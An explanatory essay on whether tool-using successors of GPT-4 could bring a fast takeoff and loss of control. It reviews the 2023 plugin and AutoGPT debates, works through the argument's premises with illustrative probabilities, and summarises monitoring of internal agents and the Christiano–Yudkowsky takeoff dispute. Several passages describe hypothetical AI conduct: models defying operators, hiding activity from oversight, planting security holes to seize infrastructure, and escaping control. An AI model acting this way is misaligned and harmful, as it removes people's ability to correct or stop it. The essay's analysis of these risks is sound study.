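# Fast takeoff from language models: could giving GPT-4's successors more control lead to rapid loss of control?

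## What does the argument claim?

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text how text tends to continue. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks. The American company OpenAI released one such model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023, and the public could use it through OpenAI's chat service, ChatGPT. By itself, a language model only produces text. But within weeks of the release, OpenAI and independent programmers had connected GPT-4 to outside software, and several writers concluded that a few more generations of models, with wide powers to act, could set off a change too fast for people to stop.

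Versions of this argument share several terms. Tool control is the ability to act outside the conversation, such as by running code, using accounts, spending money or starting other models. Scaffolding is the ordinary software around a model that feeds it information, carries out the actions it chooses and runs it again. An agent is a model with scaffolding and tools that pursues a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, too short for institutions to respond as they usually do. Loss of control means people can no longer direct, correct or switch off AI systems whose actions have major consequences.

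The argument joins two separate events, a fast takeoff and a loss of control. People could in principle stay in control through a very fast takeoff, or lose control of systems that never go far beyond human ability. Speed is also different from smoothness. *Intelligence explosion*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum much concerned with AI risk, distinguishes a "hard" takeoff from a "soft" one by speed alone. Growth can be gradual, meaning without large jumps between one system and the next, and still be fast.

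The underlying idea is much older than language models. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that machines would soon overtake human powers once they had begun to think, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge quotes the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*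 and complains that Good did not pursue its most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, which is evidence against his date but hardly against the mechanism, since he doesn't say in the passage how fast it would work. Later writers call the mechanism recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. "Intelligence explosion" now usually means an acceleration of this kind that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, though some economists reserve the phrase for growth without limit in finite time.

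### Spring 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The institute is a non-profit that works on threats to human existence, and its letter attracted signatories from well beyond its usual circle. The Decoder, a technology news site, listed Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models. The letter has since gathered 31,810 signatures.

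The letter does not quite make the fast-takeoff argument, though it is often read that way. It mentions loss of control once, in a question about whether people should risk losing control of civilization, alongside questions about propaganda and the automation of jobs. It does not mention tool use or self-improving models. Its proposed limit on training would affect how capable the next models become, but would not restrict what people may connect them to.

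The tools came a day later. *ChatGPT plugins* (OpenAI, 2023) explained that a language model can only "emit text", and that another process has to carry out any useful instructions the text contains. Plugins were to be that process. Twelve companies, including Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier, supplied the first ones, and OpenAI added a web browser and a code interpreter. Both had narrow powers. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and code ran in a closed environment with no internet connection. OpenAI also reported that its red-teamers, who attack a system to find its faults, had used plugins without safeguards to send fraudulent email and get around safety restrictions.

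Some people who tested GPT-4 before its release told the Financial Times (2023) that they were concerned about linking it to outside sources through plug-ins. Each had spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia, said the system was frozen for the moment, with no memory and no ability to keep learning. He thought that with internet access it could become a very powerful system connected to the world.

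Independent programmers moved faster than OpenAI did. On 30 March Toran Bruce Richards, a games developer in Edinburgh, published AutoGPT, free software that calls GPT-4 repeatedly to pursue a goal the user has typed in. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, explained that one piece of software chains the prompts together and a database stores earlier results. Users were soon using such programs to run sales campaigns and to write, test and debug code. The original version of BabyAGI, a simpler program by the investor Yohei Nakajima, did not carry out the actions it proposed, but other developers added that ability within weeks. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that he could easily imagine these agents being difficult to control, though the most immediate danger he saw was that they would run up large bills.

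### Two statements of the argument

A short internet forum post, published just after the plugin announcement, states the worry in its simplest form. The writer grants that GPT-4 may be unable to destroy civilization, but notes that plugins let any developer connect it to outside services, and perhaps to actions in the physical world. The writer expects companies to build language models into everything and the models to act on their own. Soon any interruption of service will be too disruptive for anyone to accept, making the change irreversible. The writer thinks the next few versions of the model, with the right feedback loop through some combination of plugins, could then produce an agent capable of catastrophe.

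The argument depends almost entirely on what "feedback loop" means, and the post doesn't define it. It may mean that the agent acts, sees the result and acts again, which AutoGPT already did clumsily. It may also mean that the model helps build a better model. These are different dangers, and evidence about one may not settle whether the other is real.

A longer essay from the first days of May 2023, which calls for a worldwide moratorium on the most general AI systems, adopts the second meaning and gives a timetable. In the writer's scenario, the next model after GPT-4 is combined with planning software, AutoGPT, plugins, some further improvements in algorithms and enthusiastic people, and together they produce its successor within weeks. That successor produces the next model in perhaps days, and the one after that arrives in hours, by which time machines alone are steering the work. The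 writer thinks that neither computing power nor data would hold the process up, because the combined system of people and machines could raise the money for them or steal them by hacking. Nobody solves the alignment problem (how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) in time, and humanity loses control of its future.

The timetable is a set of guesses, which the writer partly marks as such with question marks. It does have a definite shape, and a little arithmetic brings it out. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first successor takes 21 days and that each later one takes a seventh of the time of the one before. The waits are then 21 days, 3 days, about 10 hours and so on. However many generations follow, all the waits together come to

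21 ÷ (1 − 1/7) = 24.5 days.

So the whole sequence fits into less than a month, and the first step takes nearly all of that time. If each generation instead took a tenth longer than the last, the waits would keep growing and there would be no explosion. The recipe therefore depends on the ratio of each generation's time to the previous one's, and the essay gives no argument for the ratio it assumes. A commenter under the essay made much the same objection, that being able to afford to build the next generation of models does not show that those models will set off a rapid rise in capability. The commenter also doubted that computing hardware would improve nearly fast enough.

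### Five assumptions

Neither text lists its premises. With the gaps filled in, the argument comes to this:

1. GPT-4's successors become much more capable within a few generations.
2. People give those successors broad tool control.
3. That control lets the models speed up the making of their own successors.
4. At some point in the sequence, models act against the wishes of the people who operate them.
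5. People cannot notice this and reverse it in time.

If all five assumptions are true, a rapid loss of control follows more or less by definition, so the dispute is mainly about whether they are true.

In 2023, the claim that GPT-4's successors would be much more capable was an extrapolation. The moratorium essay argues from the steps between GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the next generation might well be superhuman, but this is a short series, and the essay doesn't measure the models on a common scale. The argument also depends on which capabilities improve. Skill at AI research matters if the danger lies in self-improvement, while skills like breaking into computers or persuading people matter if it lies in what the model does directly. A model that was only much better at translation wouldn't support the argument.

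The plugins were weak evidence about whether people would give models broad control of tools, because OpenAI had restricted them so carefully. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, doubted that they added much risk beyond what OpenAI had accepted when it let developers call its models from their own programs. A commenter replied that a user can only describe a tool to the model, which will keep making the same mistakes with it, whereas OpenAI was apparently training the model to use plugins well. The commenter inferred this from published accounts, and OpenAI's announcement does not confirm it. Demand for plugins was also uncertain. Willison (2023) noted in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* that by June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that plugins had not yet shown "product market fit", meaning that not enough people wanted them. Willison used the browser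 and the code interpreter daily but had not kept using any of the plugins from other companies.

The better case for this assumption is economic. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (October 2023) argues that AI systems don't need to plot for influence if people freely give it to them. Once agents are faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies must either deploy them widely and cut back on expensive human checks of their decisions, or lose to rivals who do. On this account, we can learn little from a clumsy first product in 2023, because the pressure begins only when agents are good enough to be worth having.

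The argument assumes that models speed up the making of their successors, which goes a step beyond Good's claim. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, but not that it would do so faster than its own designers had. Without that addition, machines could keep designing better machines, but the process would not accelerate. The 2023 versions assume less than Good's in one respect, because they do not require a machine that surpasses every human at everything. The moratorium essay counts people as part of the system that builds the first successor, so a model that made its developers much faster would be enough to start the process.

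The assumption that a model acts against its operators' wishes covers error but not misuse. When a user gave a copy of AutoGPT, named ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity, the program was obeying its user by pursuing that goal. That is misuse, which belongs to a different argument. As examples of error, Kahn mentions agents that buy things or make appointments the user never intended, and OpenAI grouped error with misalignment in the phrase "mistaken or misaligned actions." One reader of the short plugins post thought that incompetence alone made connecting GPT-4 to email and financial services wildly risky. But error is unlikely to cause a lasting loss of control, because a model that blunders has no reason to stop people from repairing the damage, while a model pursuing its own aim may have one. The moratorium essay relies on this more demanding reading, in which the model has an aim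 of its own. It argues that nobody knows how to control a superhuman system or give it the right values, so by default the system will have the wrong ones.

Whether the loss of control would be "fast" depends mostly on the last assumption, that people cannot notice and reverse the trouble in time. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, focuses on this assumption ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Katja Grace, its main author, reasons in four steps. Advancing AI may bring very rapid changes in technology and society. The faster things change, the less control people exert, since they need time to spot a problem, understand it and choose a response. The pace could become so high that human involvement is negligible. A future that people have no part in choosing is likely to be bad by human standards. She compares this to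 a car's stopping distance, since even perfect brakes are useless to a driver who has had no time to react. The page also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who focuses on the calendar time between the first serious warning incidents and the arrival of highly capable agents that understand their own situation. If that interval is short, researchers and governments have no chance to change what they do in response to the warnings.

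Grace's own counterarguments are a fair guide to where this assumption is weak. AI may help people detect and respond to dangers faster, by as much as it speeds up the dangers. It is unclear whether AI accelerates progress more than other technologies have, or how much deliberate steering has ever helped civilization survive. The same reasoning would also justify alarm about a wide range of technologies, many of which turned out to be harmless. The short plugins post answers part of this, because its argument does not rely on speed alone. If every business depends on the models, people may notice the trouble in time and still be unwilling to switch anything off.

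### Two routes

In the self-improvement version of the argument, models with control over tools rapidly produce better successors. This version depends on all five assumptions. In the direct version, a model does irreversible harm with the control it already has. This version doesn't require the assumption that models speed up the development of their successors.

Both routes appear in the 2023 texts, sometimes on the same page. After setting out the recipe, the moratorium essay also claims that even if no explosion occurs, systems only one or two generations away might take enough power from people to decide the future, because companies are so eager to put AI into critical work. *Managing AI Risks* describes a mechanism that involves no improved successor. AI assistants already help to write much of the world's computer code, so future systems could insert security holes into it and later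 exploit them to take over the computers behind banking, communications, supply chains, armed forces and governments. If they did this skillfully enough, people would find it hard to intervene.

The assumptions that the two routes share mean slightly different things in each. On the direct route, the model that has the tools disobeys. On the self-improvement route, every model that does research may be perfectly obedient, as may the people who started the work, and the problem arises only with the system they end up building. Operators on that route have to notice that a research programme is getting out of their control, which might take weeks and would leave traces in budgets and computer use. On the direct route they may have only as long as an attack lasts, but their opponent does not grow stronger in the meantime. Proof that AI research cannot accelerate would rule out only the self-improvement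 route, because a particular failure could still be quick even if capability grew gradually.

### Multiplying the assumptions

The probabilities of the assumptions can be multiplied together, provided each one is the probability that the assumption holds given that all the earlier ones do. The figures in this table are invented, only to show how the calculation works. The two columns separate the case where models speed up the development of their successors from the case where they don't.

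| Invented probability that, given everything above it in the column, | Models speed up successors | Models do not |
|---|---|---|
| successors become much more capable | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| people give them broad tool control | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| the column's heading holds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| models act against their operators' wishes | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| people cannot notice and reverse it in time | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Product** | **0.072** | **0.0108** |

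The two columns describe mutually exclusive outcomes, so their products can be added, giving a total of about 8.3%. Halving any figure in a column halves that column's product. If people were much better at catching trouble than the first column assumes, and its last figure fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the total would drop to about 2.5%. Making the same cut to the probability that models speed up their successors would lower the total only to about 3.4%, because the probability removed from the first column moves to the second. More than half of that 3.4% would come from the direct route.

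The assumptions have causes in common, so judging each one separately and multiplying the probabilities can produce a large error. Suppose GPT-4's successors are equally likely to turn out vastly better than GPT-4 or hardly better at all. If they are vastly better, let each of the last three assumptions have a probability of 0.9, and if they are hardly better, 0.1. Someone who judges these three separately will give each a probability of 0.5 and get 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The correct figure is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

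Judging the assumptions separately can also make the risk look too high. Suppose there is a 50% chance that early models misbehave openly. If they do, the probability of later disobedience is 90%, but people are watching and fail to stop it only 10% of the time. If early models instead behave so well that people stop watching, the probability of disobedience is 10% and people fail to stop it 90% of the time. The probability of disobedience that people fail to stop is 9% in both cases, but each assumption averages 50%, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. An incident in which a model defies its operators is therefore evidence about both assumptions, since it makes later disobedience more likely but less likely to take people by surprise.

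## How does a language model come to control anything?

The argument's second assumption is that people give GPT-4's successors broad control of tools. A model only emits text, so that control depends on software that runs in a loop and acts on the text.

### One task, turn by turn

Before an agent starts work, a developer writes a short description of each tool, giving its name, what it does and what information it needs. The scaffolding gives the model these descriptions along with the user's task. The model's developers have trained it to request a tool when one would help, using a fixed format such as `{"tool": "find_invoice", "number": 118}`. An ordinary program recognises the format, checks the request against any rules its owner has set, and runs the matching code. It then adds the result to the text so far and runs the model again on all of it.

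Suppose a small firm wants its agent to check whether a customer has paid invoice 118, and to send a reminder if not.

1. The model requests invoice 118. The program looks in the firm's accounts and returns the customer's name, an e-mail address and the amount due, £240.
2. The model requests a search of the bank statement for a payment of £240. The program returns an empty list.
3. The model requests a search for the customer's name instead. The program returns a payment of £204, made two weeks earlier.
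4. The model requests the sending of an e-mail that thanks the customer and mentions the missing £36. The firm has set the program to hold outgoing mail, so an employee reads the draft and clicks a button. The program sends the message and returns the word "sent".
5. The model writes a short answer for the firm. It contains no request, so the loop stops.

Nobody programmed the third turn. A conventional script would have searched for £240, found nothing and sent a demand for the full amount. The model produced a different search because its input now included the failed one. Responding to earlier results in this way makes the loop useful, but it also makes an agent's behaviour hard to list in advance.

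Only the program accessed the accounts and the mail server. It also stores the history of the task and sends it to the model again at every turn, because the model keeps no record of its own. If the program had ignored the model's requests, the model would have had no effect on anything. People could therefore always inspect or block a request before the program acts on it, though they may not be doing so.

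How much the agent can do depends on its tools. If the firm replaced its narrow tools with a single one that runs any command on its computer, the loop would stay the same, but the agent could do almost anything the computer can. A tool that starts another copy of the loop lets one agent direct many others.

### Ability, tools and permissions

A model may be able to write a damaging e-mail but have no mail tool, or have one that only saves drafts. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, build their *Loss of Control Playbook* around distinctions of this kind. They concentrate on three things that people can decide today, and leave aside a model's abilities and inclinations because researchers disagree about which ones would let a system escape control, and at what level.

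Deployment context combines a setting and a use. A model that transliterates old documents for an army and a model that helps to aim its weapons share a setting, but only the second is in a "high-stakes context". Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as internet access or the means to run code. Permissions are what it is allowed to do with them. A system may be able to reach a social media site and read its posts without permission to publish, or it may have permission to publish but no way to reach the site.

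Stix and colleagues recommend that the operator ask whether the task needs each tool, and then think through every action the tool makes possible. A tool for creating cloud computing accounts and managing their passwords, for instance, would let a system assign itself more computers or raise its own level of access. The tools that remain should have only the permissions the job requires, a rule that computer security experts call least privilege. That is not always possible. The firm's agent needs to read the bank statement, not make payments, but if the bank offers one login for both, the firm must grant both or neither.

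People set permissions in two ways. They can build a limit into the software, as the firm did when it made the program hold outgoing mail, or they can give the model an instruction, such as "never e-mail a customer without asking". An instruction takes almost no effort to add, but it works only as long as the model follows it. The argument's fourth assumption is that at some point a model acts against its operators' wishes, and in that case only the limit in the software would still restrict it.

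Stix and colleagues expect limits on tools and permissions to loosen as models improve, because every limit also makes a system less useful and they foresee the same competitive pressure as *Managing AI Risks* did. Very capable systems might also persuade people to grant more access, or find a way round the limits. The result would be a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough ability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong with it. They conclude that most paths from there eventually end badly, since nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction. This conclusion is weak as a forecast because it gives no date and many malfunctions are small. The prediction that permissions will loosen is more useful, because people can check it against what has happened.

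### What scaffolding adds

A language model on its own is badly suited to work that has many parts, involves trial and error, or depends on something it produced an hour ago. Scaffolding splits the work up, stores results and feeds errors back to the model, so the same model can finish tasks it couldn't finish alone.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic attempt to quantify such gains, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It analyses fourteen techniques that developers can apply to a finished model. Because test scores in different subjects are hard to compare, it converts each improvement into computing power. For a model trained with an amount of computation C, it measures the score with the technique added, then estimates C′, the computation that training would have needed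 to reach that score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ ÷ C.

Toolformer, a small language model with access to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, shows how this works. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and training Toolformer about 1.5 × 10²², so the gain is at least

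3.1 × 10²³ ÷ 1.5 × 10²² ≈ 20.7.

It is a minimum because a tie would have been enough, and the small model did better than the large one. Toolformer showed no significant gain on translation, although it had a translation tool.

| Technique | What it does | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | uses a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
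| WebGPT | answers questions with a web browser | over 13 on one test | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Chain of thought | reasons step by step before answering | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| LATS, an agent | tries actions, sees the results and searches among alternatives | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 |
| Verification | rates 100 candidate solutions and submits the best | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 |

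In the LATS case, GPT-3.5 inside an agent beat GPT-4 used with a simple prompt, but it needed about eighty times as much computation per problem. Much of the gain from scaffolding comes from using more computation each time the user runs the model, to get an improvement that the developer would otherwise have had to achieve through training.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. They drew on papers that introduced new techniques, which tend to report successes, and when they checked chain of thought against results from newer models, they found smaller gains. Even if a technique improves a model's arithmetic as much as twenty times the training would, the model is not as useful overall as one with that training. The measure also cannot be applied to the tasks that matter most to the fast-takeoff argument. One group of chemists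 connected GPT-4 to a robot that handles liquids. Told only to make ibuprofen, the system could look up a method, write the robot's code and draw up instructions for human helpers. A model without such tools cannot do this however much it is trained, so the gain cannot be expressed as an amount of extra training.

A limit on training, such as the one the Future of Life Institute's letter proposed, would not stop people from improving models that are already trained. A great many people can afford to do this, because adapting a finished model usually cost less than 1% of its original training, and the computation for training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety buffer, meaning that developers should introduce protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous.

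The other, less alarming consequence is that a tenfold gain from scaffolding raises ability only once. To speed up progress from one generation to the next, as the 2023 timetables require, scaffolding would have to contribute more each time. Davidson and colleagues did not know how far the gains from different techniques would add up or how they would change with larger models.

### Why AutoGPT failed

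AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in a loop and had it write and rank its own list of tasks. In *On AutoGPT*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that this had accomplished nothing, though he allowed that some people found it useful for market research. Otherwise it strayed from its task, repeated the same steps or left work unfinished. Most of the favourable reports described things GPT-4 could do anyway, with AutoGPT saving the user a few prompts. A more careful test, summarised by Davidson and colleagues, gave four agents tasks relevant to surviving and copying themselves without human help. The agents could generally do the easiest tasks, such as finding a password among a computer's files, but none managed the harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet.

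An agent can go from useless to useful when its model becomes only a few percentage points more reliable at each step. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each step has the same, independent chance of success, and a single mistake ruins the result. An agent that is 95% reliable per step finishes about 8% of its tasks (0.95⁵⁰). At 99% it finishes 61%, and at 99.9% it finishes 95%. Real agents can repair some mistakes, which improves the odds, but AutoGPT often used a mistaken result in the next step instead.

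People disagreed at the time about whether the fault could be fixed. Mowshowitz reports that the writer Sarah Constantin thought a dangerous agent would need a causal model of the world and a goal that stays fixed as its understanding changes, and that such an agent was unlikely in the 2020s. Mowshowitz replied that a few years of people tinkering with the software would make it persistent enough.

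Agents did become much more persistent, though probably more through training than through tinkering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on its general index of model ability accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in the length of tasks models can complete accelerated by 40% in October 2024. Both dates roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. If the task is to repair software, the successful attempts tend to be those in which the model tests a change, finds the error and tries again. AutoGPT was meant to impose these habits from outside on a model that had little training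 in them. The timing doesn't prove that training made agents more persistent, but that explanation fits how the early agents failed.

Mowshowitz was glad that people were building agents early, while the agents were still bad. He feared what he called an agent overhang, in which models become very capable before anyone connects them to anything, so that a powerful agent appears all at once when someone finally does. The world could avoid this if everybody refrained from building agents, but AutoGPT had just shown that they would not. He thought it was better to connect weak models immediately and meet stronger agents gradually, with chances to correct errors along the way. On his reasoning, the second assumption is partly a safeguard, because early tool control brings early warnings. He gives less weight to the drawback that companies will already have the connections and habits that let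 a dangerous model act by the time one arrives.

### From plugins to fleets

With plugins, OpenAI decided which outside services a model could reach. It gave up most of that role in June 2023, when it added function calling to the interface that other companies' programs use to access its models. Any developer could now describe their own functions and receive the model's requests in a fixed format. The developer's program determined what happened next.

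Coding agents gave language models still more control, because they usually have a command line, which can run any command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, increasingly let it run without approving its actions by hand. The longest one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. This is roughly what Stix and colleagues predicted, on a small scale, though experienced users may also have learned which jobs are safe to leave alone. Anthropic also reports that on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, the share of projects that show signs of a coding agent has more than doubled since late 2025.

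In computer use, which Anthropic first offered to developers in October 2024, the model receives a picture of a screen and returns mouse movements and keystrokes. The model can use any program made for people, so nobody has to build a connection to each service, and it has all the permissions of the logged-in account. Agents still need someone to watch them, because they fail about a third of the time on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks. Their success rate on the test has risen from about 12% to 66%, according to Claw Times, a news site summarising Stanford University's 2026 AI Index.

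The largest known concentrations of agents are inside the companies that make the models. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures about its own operations in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported from that post that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated checks, and about 50 a week reach a person.

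At this scale, no one does the job of the employee who clicked a button in the invoice example. If approving a decision took ten seconds, approving a billion would take more than 17,000 people a month of full-time work. Anthropic can still block a request before it goes through, but software makes that decision instead of a person. The figures come from Anthropic itself, and the number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones the monitor missed.

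### Is broad control slow to arrive?

The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They distinguish four things that people tend to confuse. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which its use spreads. Each takes time, and diffusion may have to wait for changes in law, social norms and how firms are organised. They argue that diffusion is slow in fields where mistakes endanger people.

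AutoGPT fits this account well. The underlying model could do many of the single steps, but the product was not worth having. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's set of slides based on the essay, stresses this gap between what a model can do and what a product does reliably. The account also makes clear that people have to give models control, which corrects the impression from the 2023 texts that models gain it as they become more intelligent. For example, somebody at a bank has to connect a model to the payment system, however intelligent the model is, and a cautious bank will begin with a task where mistakes do little harm.

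But choice governs only the access that people knowingly give, not the access a system gets by breaking into a computer, which is one form of the direct route. Narayanan and Kapoor don't use slow diffusion as a general argument for safety. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain that it supports their view of the labour market, where firms must build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new ability has much effect. Their view of misuse rests on resilience, meaning defences spread across society.

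Data on where agents work partly support them. The Decoder reported in 2026 that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool requests agents made through Anthropic's public interface, and that other industries had barely started using agents. The data cover only the customers of one company with a popular coding product, so they may overstate the concentration. Even so, three years after the plugins, broad tool control was common in software engineering and rare in most other fields.

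People build AI systems through that same line of work. The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor list are also lowest inside an AI company, which builds the tools itself, has staff who are used to changing how they work, and needs no outside customer's consent to try an agent on its own code. By Anthropic's count, its model Claude already "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. That figure doesn't measure how much faster the research goes, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers an outside view of the speedup. Stix and colleagues classify AI research as a high-stakes setting, alongside armed forces and critical infrastructure, because of the danger of a runaway acceleration. If they are right, adoption has been very fast in at least one high-stakes setting.

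The second assumption is therefore better supported for the self-improvement route than for the direct one. The self-improvement route requires agents to have broad control of tools in only a handful of companies, and at Anthropic they have it, subject to the monitor. The direct route requires agents to have access to systems where a failure would be irreversible, and there is much less evidence of that in the figures. The routes overlap, though, because the security holes that *Managing AI Risks* warned of could reach a bank through software written elsewhere, even if no agent has ever had access to the bank's own systems.

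## Do new models gain ability in jumps or gradually?

The argument's first assumption is that GPT-4's successors become much more capable within a few generations. This could happen through many small steps in quick succession, or one model could have abilities that no earlier model had. The main objection to a fast takeoff is that technologies almost always improve in small steps, so people should encounter a mildly dangerous system well before a very dangerous one.

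### A dispute older than GPT-4

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, argued for the gradual view in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to warn that AI could destroy humanity, replied point by point in September 2021. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) then debated the question in a live chat and agreed on little.

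Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute, says world output now doubles about every 25 years. That is growth of 2.8% a year, whereas doubling in four years takes 19% a year, so "slow" here is much faster than the word usually implies. AI Impacts quotes definitions by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a fast one lasts minutes to days.

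*A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how little separates the two sides of Christiano's line. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that total output is simply AI output plus human output, and suppose AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 1, the economy develops like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
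| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the four years before year 0, and with ordinary growth in human output it would more than double. The first one-year doubling comes immediately afterwards, so the takeoff counts as slow, even though the economy looks nearly normal two years before year 0. If AI output quadrupled each year instead of tripling, the first one-year doubling would begin before any four-year doubling was complete, and the takeoff would count as fast by the same test.

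Christiano argues that a slightly worse AI will come before an extremely powerful one, because a worse version of something is usually easier to build, and that this earlier AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. Investors' incentives give both claims some support. If someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone else could have profited by spending half as much on an AI that merely transformed it. Christiano was not certain of this, and still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

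Yudkowsky disputed the second step, replying that there is always some precursor but it need not have a proportionate effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their aeroplane, but none of them flew 80% slower. His favourite example was evolution. Chimpanzees have, by his rough estimate, at least 95% of the machinery of a human brain, but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the planet. A small change to an ape's brain produced an animal that could eventually build nuclear reactors, so small changes to a design can sometimes bring very general ability.

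Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, while AI companies constantly select their products for usefulness. They have probably already found any simple change that would make a model ten times as useful. Yudkowsky objected that this shows only that AI might develop differently. Christiano's answer seems good enough to rule out basing a forecast on the chimpanzee comparison, but it applies only to abilities that developers are trying to improve. Christiano himself observed that features of a technology often change rapidly when nobody is optimising them, and the ability to deceive an operator could be one of those features.

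They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky took it as proof that AI breaks trends. Christiano expected the jump to look smaller after accounting for the money spent, since a rich laboratory had entered a field where few people had worked seriously. He thought an AI capable of transforming the world would have to outdo an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars and left few easy gains.

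Yudkowsky's other replies would hold even if ability grew smoothly. A small change can have a large effect when it crosses a threshold, as in a nuclear reactor. If each fission causes an average of 0.999 further fissions, the reaction shrinks to about a third of its size after a thousand generations. At 1.001, it grows to 2.7 times its size. After ten thousand generations, the first reaction has practically died out and the second is about 22,000 times as large. (Whether AI research works like this is a separate matter.) Incentives can have thresholds too. An AI that can hide 95% of its activity has good reason to behave, because its operators would catch it, but an AI that can hide everything doesn't have that reason. There might also be no warning in economic figures. Yudkowsky expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep world output on its usual trend until an abrupt end.

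This makes Christiano's test hard to use in advance. World output has grown at about its normal rate since GPT-4. Yudkowsky predicted normal growth for the whole period before a catastrophe, and Christiano could accept it for the early part of that period, so this growth is consistent with both views. Measurements of the models' abilities are more informative, but they are evidence only about whether ability jumps, not about whether its consequences do.

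The two men found one prediction about ability on which they differed. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano accepted that he had lost. Since Yudkowsky had thought the result twice as likely, someone who had trusted them equally should now favour him by two to one. If no AI had won, that person should have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to one (0.92 ÷ 0.84). Even two to one may be too strong, because Christiano said that neither of them had studied the question carefully.

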